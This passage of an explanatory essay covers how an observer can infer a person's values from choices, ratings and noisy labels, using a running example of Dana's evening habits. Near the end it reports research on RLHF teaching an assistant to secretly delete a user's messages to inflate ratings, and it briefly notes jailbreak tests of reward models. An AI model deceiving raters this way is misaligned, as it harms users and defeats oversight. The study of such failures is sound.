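0.4 × start + 0.6 × absorbed − scroll = 0.2

Subtracting this from Dana's equation again shows that the reward for an evening in B is 2 higher than the reward for starting a novel. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues proved in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their discount factors and their rewards. The weak point is the assumption that the people being compared want the same things. If the flatmate were as patient as Dana but got only 1.33 from an evening in B, his behavior would be exactly the same.

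A deadline lets an observer see one person choose over different time horizons. Suppose Dana is on holiday and will leave both her phone and her books behind when she goes. On the last evening she has no future to consider, so she starts a novel only 27% of the time. On the evening before, she does so 48% of the time. These two figures are enough to recover her rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that stay fixed until the deadline, provided that the observer knows the value of the final situation and the person's actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

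If the rewards may change from one evening to the next, the ambiguity comes back in full. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) propose choosing the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes, but the true number may be higher. They justify choosing the minimum partly by Occam's razor, and a person whose tastes drift a little every evening would violate the assumption that changes are rare.

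### Why uncertain decisions reveal more than obvious ones

An observer can also learn from decisions in which the person doesn't know what the right answer is. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who face a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor can treat someone who is well or fail to treat someone who is ill. Let the first error cost c and the second 1 − c. If a patient has a heart attack with probability q, then

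expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

and treating is at least as good whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows each patient's q can therefore read off c as the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treats patients with a 12% chance of a heart attack but not those with an 8% chance, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.1, missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

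Now suppose the doctor knows from a perfect test which patients are ill. Every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones will treat the ill patients and nobody else, whether c is 0.01 or 0.99. We therefore can't infer how a doctor weighs errors from these decisions, however many we observe.

Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions an observer needs. The number is proportional to 1/(p × ε), where ε is the error the observer will accept in c, and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving either the accepted error or the share of borderline cases doubles the number of patients needed. This is consistent with Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which choices from the harder pairs better predicted later choices.

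The assistant could look at which novels Dana starts when reviews are mixed. If her cutoff is a 30% chance of enjoying the book, then a wasted evening is 3/7 as bad for her as missing a good book. To work this out, the assistant has to know what she thinks the chances are. If she starts a book because she thinks she has a 60% chance of enjoying it, and the true chance is 30%, an assistant that uses the true figure will conclude that she minds wasted evenings less than she does. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities. They also extend the result to some people who don't make the best possible decisions, such as a doctor who ignores part of the medical record.

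### What other kinds of evidence leave open

Skalse and colleagues classify each kind of evidence by the changes to a reward function that it could not detect, even with unlimited data. One kind is strictly less informative than another if it misses every change the other misses and some that the other detects. The table gives their results for a fixed environment and, where choices are noisy, a known β. Rewards for things that can never happen remain unknown in every case.

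| Evidence | What else remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of short stretches of experience | Nothing |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete courses of events | Shaping, if h is the same in every starting situation |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses of events | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Boltzmann choices of action | All shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
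| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Choices that are always the best available | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

Comparisons of short stretches are informative because they can isolate a single evening. If the assistant asks Dana whether she would rather spend one evening scrolling or reading the opening of a novel, with nothing to follow, she will pick scrolling 73% of the time. Someone with the altered rewards would almost always pick the novel. This result assumes that Dana can ignore the future when she answers. If she picks the novel because she is thinking of later chapters, her answer reflects long-run value and the shaping ambiguity returns.

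The table also shows that noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones, again because the frequency of Boltzmann errors reveals the size of the gap in value between the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not produce it.

Ambiguity about the rewards for possible results can be as damaging as shaping when the environment changes. Suppose a novel has an even chance of gripping Dana, and the true reward for starting one is 0 either way. A reward of 10 if it grips her and −10 if it doesn't has the same average, so we can't rule it out from her choices. If better recommendations raise the chance of a gripping novel to 90%, the false rewards give starting one an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action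 whose probabilities change in this way, the expected reward calculated from the learnt function could be any number. A designer can avoid this problem by requiring rewards to depend only on the situation and the action, but that restriction may also be false.

Combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each rules out something the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. Dana's assistant might learn more from a month with a different library app than from years of additional evenings with the old one.

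## Can many noisy labels make up for the lack of a true one?

Dana's assistant could also collect several kinds of evidence about the same evening. At nine o'clock it asks what she wants to do, then records what she does, and the next morning asks which activity she would rather have chosen. Her statement, choice and rating are three weak labels for whether reading or scrolling was worth more to her that evening. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that several weak labels can be used to estimate how accurate each one is, even if nobody sees a correct answer. The main condition is that the labels' errors are independent given the truth, so that knowing one label is wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong.

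### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

The method began with medical records, in which several observers may record the same fact about a patient and some get it wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their algorithm, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out, uses a guess at the error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for each patient. It then recalculates the error rates as if those probabilities were the truth, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

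In 2016 Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced data programming, which replaces most of the human labellers with short programs. For example, a system for finding television interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders might combine a face recogniser with a program that searches the captions for his name. According to *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026), such systems use Dawid and Skene's statistical models, adapted to programs that often abstain. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the source of the Sanders example, replaces the repeated guessing with a formula that needs only three labellers at a time.

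Suppose three doctors judge whether patients have a disease. The truth is +1 for a patient who has it and −1 for one who doesn't, and each doctor gives a label of +1 or −1. Each doctor is equally likely to err in either direction. Define

score = average of (label × truth) = P(right) − P(wrong)

so doctors who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody can calculate these scores directly without the truth. But the truth multiplied by itself is always 1, so the product of two doctors' labels equals (label 1 × truth) × (label 2 × truth). If their errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

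average of (label 1 × label 2) = score 1 × score 2

The left side is simply how often the two doctors agree minus how often they disagree. The first two are both right on 72% of patients and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74% and the average is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. For the first and third doctors it is 0.32, and for the second and third it is 0.24. Then

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = (score 1)² = 0.64

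and the first doctor's score is 0.8. Two doctors would not be enough, because 0.48 could be 0.8 × 0.6 or 0.96 × 0.5.

These scores also show how to combine the labels. If half of the patients are ill and all three doctors say a patient is ill, the odds of illness are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If only the first doctor says "ill", the probability is 49%, because that doctor's label almost offsets the two less accurate ones. A majority vote would give all three labels equal weight.

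0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. Scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 produce the same three averages, and would mean that the doctors are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires an assumption about whether at least one labeller is right more or less than half the time, and Fu and colleagues assume that labels are better than random on average. This is easy to accept for doctors. For Dana, it is a normative assumption that her statements and choices mostly favour what she values. Without it, the calculation can't rule out that her labels are mostly wrong.

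The assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions matters less. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the method to unequal error rates, provided that the labellers are still independent and we know what share of patients are ill.

### When the labels share a cause

Suppose the assistant applies the formula to Dana's statement, choice and rating, but all three follow what feels good at the moment. Her statement matches that feeling on 90% of evenings, her choice on 80%, and her rating the next morning on 70%, because she partly remembers which option appealed to her. If the mismatches are independent, the average products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula returns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

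These scores are correct for Dana's feelings, not her values. Since she scrolls on 70% of evenings, scrolling must feel better on five evenings in six (5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7). All three labels favour scrolling on about 42% of evenings, and the method then gives a 99.8% probability that scrolling is the true answer. If Dana values reading more every evening, the method is wrong on all of those evenings. The "true answer" in the calculation is only whatever unseen quantity explains why the labels agree.

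More evenings would make the estimates more precise without changing what they measure. The assistant would need many evenings to get that precision, because the formula divides by an average that should be 0.24 and, after two months, has a standard error of about 0.13. A fourth label would allow a check, since the six average products of pairs of labels would have to fit only four scores. But the check would still pass if the fourth label also followed her feelings.

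The results can be worse when only some labels share a cause. Suppose Dana's statement is right about her values 80% of the time, with independent errors. Her choice and rating are each right only 60% of the time, but both follow her mood, so they agree on 80% of evenings. The average product is 0.12 for the statement with either of the others, and 0.6 for the choice with the rating. The formula then estimates that her statement is 58% accurate and her choice 89%. Because the choice and rating agree so often, it overestimates their accuracy and gives the least weight to her statement, the most accurate of the three.

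Shared causes of error are hard to avoid when the labels are about values. One person's statements, choices and ratings are all affected by the same moods and habits, and Dana may rate an evening too highly because she doesn't like to think she wasted it. Using different people helps only if they have different biases. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 raters is about as precise as the average of five independent ones. Language models that act as judges have the same problem, and *VoirDire* (2026) notes that combining several can reduce individual noise without removing a bias they share.

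### Doing without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study language models that sort texts into two classes, such as toxic and harmless. They allow the models' errors to depend on each other in any way, rather than assuming independence, because such models share training data and methods. The true share of toxic texts could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever the labels are, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones doesn't help, because unrelated labels satisfy that condition too.

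Outside evidence about accuracy does help. If a label is right at least a fraction *a* of the time when the true answer is yes, and at least a fraction *b* of the time when it is no, then

(share labelled yes + b − 1) / b ≤ true share ≤ (share labelled yes) / a

Dana reads on 30% of evenings. Suppose she chooses correctly at least 80% of the time, both on evenings when reading is worth more to her and on evenings when it isn't. Then reading is worth more to her on between 12.5% and 37.5% of evenings. This range is informative and doesn't require assuming independence. But to justify the 80%, someone would have to know the right choice for a sample of evenings.

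A less drastic approach is to include the shared causes in the model. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that score other models' answers and may all favour long ones. It separates the judges' scores into several hidden factors, one of which is the true quality of the answer. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. Someone still has to determine which factor is quality. By default, *CARE* chooses the one that accounts for the most shared variation, but for Dana that could easily be her mood. Where the default may fail, the paper suggests using a small set of human ratings.

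### Hidden context and the Borda count

So far we have assumed a single truth that each label gets right or wrong. Labels may also differ because the people who give them want different things, or because one person wants different things in different situations. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. Their opening example is a chatbot for students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a single reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons therefore makes it mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the poorest.

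They prove that fitting Boltzmann's formula to such data ranks options by a voting rule, the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each option, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, which we can treat here as ways to spend an evening. Dana's assistant pools comparisons from three groups of users without recording which group each user belongs to.

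| | Scrolling | Reading | Television | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 10 | 3 | 2 | Scrolling, reading, television |
| Value to 30% of users | 0 | 3 | 2 | Reading, television, scrolling |
| Value to 10% of users | 0 | 1 | 2 | Television, reading, scrolling |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | Scrolling, reading, television |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | Reading, scrolling, television |

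Scrolling beats each of the other options in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.57. Reading loses to scrolling but beats television 90% of the time, which gives (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The assistant will learn to put reading first, then scrolling, then television. No group has that order, and it contradicts both the average values and the 60% majority that prefers scrolling to reading.

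Including television as an option changes which option wins, although hardly anyone wants television. If the assistant had asked only about scrolling and reading, scrolling would have come first. Users can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like scrolling falsely claimed to prefer television to reading, the Borda count of reading would fall to 0.40 and scrolling would win.

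The best-fitting rewards in this example are about 1.17 for reading, 1.03 for scrolling and 0 for television. They imply that users pick scrolling over reading 46% of the time, but users actually do so 60% of the time. This misfit indicates that a single Boltzmann model is wrong, but it doesn't show why. With only two options, there would be no misfit, because some pair of rewards will always fit.

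Comparisons also can't reveal average values in general, however many there are. Suppose half of the users value reading 3 points more than scrolling and the other half value it 1 point less. On average, reading is worth 1 point more. If the first half instead value reading 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less, it is worth 1 point less on average. Comparisons split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learnt order matches the average if each option's value varies independently and in the same way around its own average. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the grant matters far more to some users than the alternatives do.

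Hidden context also affects real training data. In one dataset from Anthropic, raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward functions to these comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward function fitted only to harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of the prompts, and the one fitted to both kinds did so on 25.1%. Their alternative method estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, the harmful answer scored higher on 13.4% of prompts in the better of two versions. Accuracy at recognising helpful responses fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

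### Telling error from disagreement

When ratings of a response vary widely, people may disagree about it or may be judging it carelessly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one reply and 40% another. Everyone may prefer the first but pick the wrong one 40% of the time, or 40% may really prefer the second. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because raters would repeat their answers only 52% of the time in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and every time in the second. Most datasets don't include repeat answers from the same raters.

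Recent methods use different kinds of data instead. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe a person's values in words from some of their ratings, then predicts their other ratings from that description. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits several reward functions so that the share of functions favouring each response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an AI judge departs from human raters on some comparisons and subtracts that bias from the judge's results on the rest.

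| Method | What it treats as error | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Nothing in particular, since error and disagreement both widen the range | Ordinary comparisons |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Departures from a person's own pattern | Several ratings linked to each person |
| Halpern and colleagues | Nothing, since every difference counts as a preference | Several annotators for each comparison, without their identities |
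| Xia and colleagues | Differences between AI and human labels | A smaller set of human-labelled comparisons |
| Zhao and colleagues | Individual noise and every shared factor except quality | Several judges' scores for the same answers, and sometimes a few human ratings |

Linking ratings to people seems the most useful of these for separating noise from disagreement. If a person's past ratings improve predictions of their later ones, the differences between people can't all be random. Sorensen and colleagues found this improvement in all four of their large datasets, and the written descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. In the datasets on toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into just two groups kept more than half of that information. Demographic information helped much less, except with political opinions.

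Much less can be inferred without knowing who gave each answer. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same share of people choosing each option. If half of Dana's fellow users rank scrolling above reading above television and the other half rank them in reverse, every comparison splits 50–50. The same would happen if everyone answered by flipping a coin, and Halpern and colleagues' method would represent those coin flips as a diverse set of values.

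Xia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking human labels as the standard, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human ratings cheaply. But if flattery misleads the raters, a perfect correction will make the AI judge prefer flattery as often as they do. Linked ratings don't solve this either because, like a retest, they can't expose a consistent bias.

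## What would identify the preferences of people who make systematic mistakes?

An observer can't determine which of a person's choices are mistakes just by collecting more labels or observing more behaviour, so they have to assume something about how the person errs. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several such assumptions, which differ in how much they let an observer infer, whether any data could contradict them, and how they define a mistake.

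### Assuming the form of the bias

An observer might assume that the mistake has a known form, such as present bias. Economists often describe present bias with an extra discount factor, b, applied to everything that is not immediate. Suppose scrolling gives Dana 6 now, while reading gives her 2 now and 8 tomorrow, when she is better rested and has something to think about. Suppose also that b is 0.4 and that γ is 1, which means there is no other discounting.

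| When Dana chooses | Scrolling | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| In the evening itself | 6 | 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 |
| The day before | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 4 |

She plans to read, but when the evening comes she prefers to scroll. If she also makes Boltzmann errors with a β of 1, she scrolls on 69% of evenings, almost exactly the rate in the real record, and 83% of her plans are to read.

These two percentages are not enough to calculate b, because they also depend on how much she enjoys each activity. One more kind of choice fills the gap. Suppose that on some evenings reading brings no benefit tomorrow, perhaps because she has to get up at four and will be exhausted whatever she does. Only the immediate pleasures then count, and she scrolls 98% of the time. The logarithms of her odds of reading are

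evening, with a benefit tomorrow = −0.8

evening, with no benefit tomorrow = −4

day before, with a benefit on the day after reading = 1.6

The first two differ by 3.2, which is the weight tomorrow's benefit carries in the evening. That benefit carries the same weight when she plans, but b reduces the immediate advantage of scrolling from 4 to 4b. So 1.6 = 3.2 − 4b, and b is 0.4. The observer does not need to know β, provided it is the same when she plans as when she acts.

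We can also use data to test the form of the bias. Another common model divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, so the discount keeps growing with delay. With k at 1.5, tomorrow again counts for 0.4 of today, and Dana's evening choices stay the same. But a day ahead, reading is now worth only 2.8 to her and scrolling 2.4, so she would plan to read about 60% of the time instead of 83%.

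The calculation fails if Dana's values change between the time she plans and the time she acts. She might have no present bias, but be so tired by nine o'clock that reading really is worth only 5.2 to her. The assistant could check this by asking for her plans on days when she knows she will be tired. If she still plans to read as often, tiredness is a less likely explanation, unless she is bad at predicting how tired she will feel.

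A correct value of b measures how much less weight Dana gives tomorrow's benefits when the evening arrives than when she plans, but it doesn't establish that she ought to read. Most economists who use the model treat the evening weights as the error, which makes reading worth 10 to her and scrolling 6. Someone else could argue that people who plan a day ahead are too ready to sacrifice pleasures they can't yet feel, and that Dana knows best in the evening. Both accounts predict the same choices, so treating the plan as correct is a normative assumption.

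Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that infers a person's tastes, beliefs and biases together. It starts with a wide range of possible people, who differ in what they like, what they know, how erratically they choose and how steeply they discount the future (the value of a reward delayed by d is divided by 1 + kd, so a larger k means steeper discounting). It then uses Bayes' rule to favour those more likely to have acted as the observed person did.

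In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop near the end and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, and she would have gone there if she had wanted a donut from the start. Her route is therefore evidence that she planned to eat at the café and abandoned the plan. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Dana would be acting like Beth if she left her phone in another room before sitting down to read. Doing so would provide evidence about her preferences that a count of how she spends her evenings doesn't.

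Given three episodes in which a person chose the donut shop twice and the café once, the algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues also showed the episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. This is weak support for the algorithm, since 50 coin flips would come up at least 54% heads about a third of the time. The algorithm's probability and the human judges' split were both close to even, although the person chose donuts more often.

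Alice's route is evidence of temptation only if she knew about the closer shop. When the researchers did not specify what she knew, people more often explained such routes by false beliefs or ordinary tastes than by temptation. Human judges also bring their own normative assumptions, perhaps that donuts are tempting and vegetarian cafés are not. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to using human judges as the standard.

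### Deciding which choices count

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people without modelling how they make mistakes. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the order of a list. These conditions may affect what a person picks, but the observer treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. Bernheim and Rangel proved that this ranking contains no cycles, however inconsistent the person's choices are.

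The ranking may have gaps, however. Suppose Dana never does her tax return when she could read or scroll, and she reads when her phone is in another room but scrolls when it is nearby. Reading and scrolling then both rank as better for her than taxes, but neither ranks above the other, so her preferences are only partially identified.

To fill the gaps, an observer can exclude suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding those in which a person misunderstood the options, and there may be factual evidence of the misunderstanding. If Dana downloads a cookery book because its title made it look like a crime novel, the download is weak evidence of whether she likes cookery. Temptation is harder to handle, because she knows what an evening of scrolling is like. An observer who excludes the choices she makes with the phone beside her will conclude that reading is better for her, while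 one who excludes the other choices will conclude that scrolling is. Observing her choices cannot determine which ones to exclude.

The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck applied a related idea in 2020 to defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Suppose a phone company has two settings for evening notifications, "hold until morning" and "let through", and assigns the default at random. 80% of users end up with "hold until morning" when it is the default, but only 30% do when the default is "let through".

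If we now assume that nobody rejects an option just because it is the default, then nobody chooses to hold notifications only because the default is to let them through. The users must then divide as follows.

| Type of user | Choice if the default is "hold" | Choice if the default is "let through" | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | Hold | Hold | 30% |
| Always let through | Let through | Let through | 20% |
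| Follow the default | Hold | Let through | 50% |

If people who make the same choice under both defaults are choosing what they prefer, at least 30% of users prefer to hold notifications and at least 20% prefer to let them through. We can't tell what the other 50% prefer, because their choices change with the default. The share of users who prefer to hold notifications is therefore between 30% and 80%.

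To get a single figure, Goldin and Reck also consider the assumption that people who follow the default have the same mix of preferences as people who don't. Of the users who choose consistently, 30 out of every 50 prefer to hold notifications, so the estimate for everyone is 60%. The assumption could easily be false, because users who follow the default might be new to the phone or might not get enough messages to care. If only 30% of them prefer to hold notifications, the true figure is 45%. A weaker version of the assumption is that the mix is the same only among people who are alike in recorded characteristics such as age. The overall estimate is then an average across these groups.

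The company could test some of these assumptions. It could show the same users both defaults at different times and look for people who choose the opposite of whichever default they get. If 20% of users did this, then only 10% would always hold notifications, nobody would always let them through, and the share who truly prefer holding them could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. But no such test exists for the assumption that people who make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose, because the method detects a mistake only when changing the default changes the choice. For example, a user might find every buzz distracting but let notifications through under either default because she can't bear to miss anything. The method would count her as preferring to let them through.

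The observer also has to assume that the default is irrelevant to what people want. This seems reasonable for notifications, but some users may take a default as advice from a company that knows more than they do. In that case, following the default may be sensible, and the observer should disregard the choice users make when the company based the default on poor information.

### Learning the bias where the reward is known

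Another proposal is to measure a person's mistakes in a task where their goal is known, and then allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. Suppose Dana is indifferent between £4 now and £10 tomorrow. If she values each pound equally, b is 0.4 for money. Her evening choices showed that tomorrow's benefit from reading carries a weight of 3.2 in the moment. If b is also 0.4 for reading, that benefit is really worth 3.2/0.4 = 8, and reading is better than scrolling by 4. But she may discount money more heavily than rest. If b is 0.9 for reading, the benefit is worth only about 3.6, and scrolling is better, as it is whenever b for reading is above 0.8.

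Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's whole planner in this way. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They first trained it to reproduce what a person did in tasks with known rewards. Then they kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that made it reproduce the person's behaviour in other tasks.

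The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares on each grid carried a reward or a penalty. Some were perfectly rational, while others were present-biased, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind also had a version that made Boltzmann errors. The network learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

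The researchers also tested a method that uses no known rewards but assumes people are close to rational. It starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour. For each method, they calculated how much true reward a system would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards.

| Method | Share of the maximum true reward, averaged over all simulated people |
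|---|---|
| Assume that people always choose the best option | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from a rational planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Adjust planner and rewards together with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from the network's inaccurate planning. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact planner also did well with most of the biased people who made no random errors. It did much worse with some of the people who made random errors, recovering 8.7% for the Boltzmann version of the rational person,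 and it averaged 71.9% overall. Since real people make random errors, the results favour learning the planner more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The last row of the table shows in practice why a good fit does not identify values. When the simulated person was rational, the method that did not start from a rational planner correctly predicted 72.4% of their actions on new grids, more than any other method. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The method that started from a rational planner predicted only 63.6% of the actions but recovered 88.5% of the reward. Without that starting point, nothing ruled out a planner that avoids reward.

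The approach also requires people to err in the same way in both kinds of task. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because people may have different habits and rules of thumb for different activities. A researcher can test it partially by learning a planner from one task with known rewards and trying it on another. But nobody can run that test on Dana's evenings, because the rewards there are what the researcher is trying to learn. Treating a real person's reward as "known" is also a normative assumption, because Dana may play a game for money and still lose on purpose to cheer up her flatmate.

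In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without using the planner. They collect many examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, and train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour can then be any sign of what a person wants, including a gesture.

They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a particular place. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the right place and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards ended up 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods for imitating the demonstrator made no progress. The network also worked well when the demonstrations were wrong in a regular way, such as reaching for a point displaced from the goal.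 Random errors did more damage because, unlike regular errors, they destroy information and can't be reversed. On Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, the method did at least as well as theirs for every kind of simulated person.

These results required a large supply of correct answers. In most of the robot experiments, the network was trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and the true reward for 10,000 situations. When there were 80 tasks with 100 rewards each, and the demonstrations circled around the wrong spot, the robot got only 2% of the way to the goal in the pick-and-place task. True rewards are easy to get in a simulation because a programmer wrote them. For Dana's evenings, the normative assumption would enter through the choice of correct answers, since somebody would have to find a large group of people whose real values were already known, or declare some other evidence,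 such as what people say after a month's reflection, to be the true answer.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and some technical conditions, the method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour. Even so, it may not identify an individual's reward function. Suppose that among people who behave exactly as Dana does, 60% value reading 4 points more than scrolling and 40% value it 2 points less. The network will learn the average, 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 in favour of reading. It will recommend reading to all of them, which is wrong for 40%.

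The guarantee also holds only if the people the system serves resemble those in its training data. A developer can check whether the two groups behave similarly, but not whether they do so for the same reasons. If the training data came from students with exams to pass, a larger share of them than of the system's users may have wanted to be reading.

### When a rater has the facts wrong

Some mistakes come from false beliefs about what happened. Suppose Dana's assistant filters her messages, and she rates it each evening after looking at her inbox. To her, an evening when nobody writes is worth 0, an evening when a message interrupts her reading is worth −2, and an evening when the assistant deletes a message without telling her is worth −10. When her inbox is empty, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody wrote and a 10% chance that the assistant deleted something. An empty inbox is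 therefore worth −1 to her on average, so she rates it above an inbox with a message. Standard RLHF assumes that she knows what happened, so it will teach the assistant to delete her messages.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this deceptive inflation, because the system gets better ratings by making its work look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which a system does worse work to prove to the rater that it is doing well. An assistant would be overjustifying if it filled Dana's evening with reports on every message it had handled. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a system that RLHF leads away from the best policy must show at least one of these faults.

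A better human model would treat Dana's rating as a judgement of what she believes happened. Write N for the value of an evening when nobody wrote and D for one with a deleted message. Her rating of the empty inbox then gives

0.9 × N + 0.1 × D = −1

The true values, N = 0 and D = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do N = −2 and D = 8, which would mean she likes having her messages deleted. So even an assistant that knows her beliefs exactly might learn to delete messages.

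Now suppose she also sees an empty inbox on her birthday, when she thinks it equally likely that the assistant deleted something. If a message matters as much to her on that day as on any other, she rates the empty inbox at −5, which gives

0.5 × N + 0.5 × D = −5

The two equations together have only one solution, N = 0 and D = −10. The assistant can now learn that she hates deletions, although she has never knowingly seen one.

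Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Call the total reward of a whole course of events its return, written G. Let B be a table with a row for each thing the rater might see, listing how likely she then thinks each course of events is. Her feedback depends on the expected returns, B × G. If we add some other function G′ to the returns, her feedback stays the same whenever B × G′ = 0. Her feedback therefore determines the return, up to an added constant, exactly when

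B × G′ = 0 only if G′ = 0

for every G′ that some reward function could produce. In other words, her beliefs have to vary enough that any real change in her values would alter at least one of her ratings. On ordinary evenings alone, raising D by 18 and lowering N by 2 alters none of them.

The result assumes that the rater follows the Boltzmann model given her beliefs, and that the observer knows those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, small enough errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. How small they must be depends on how much her beliefs vary. Suppose Dana thought a deletion was 12% likely on her birthday, instead of 50%. An assistant that took the figure to be 11% would then estimate the cost of a deletion at 19 instead of 10.

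Researchers tested RLHF in four simulated cases, specifying the simulated rater's beliefs themselves. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took those beliefs into account found it in three cases. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the return, which leaves two successes attributable to the method.

For a complicated task, nobody has beliefs about every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that a rater thinks in terms of a few features and adds up their values. For computer code, the features might be whether it works and whether it contains a security flaw. If the rater never notices a flaw, her ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward function that favours flaws fits her ratings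 perfectly.
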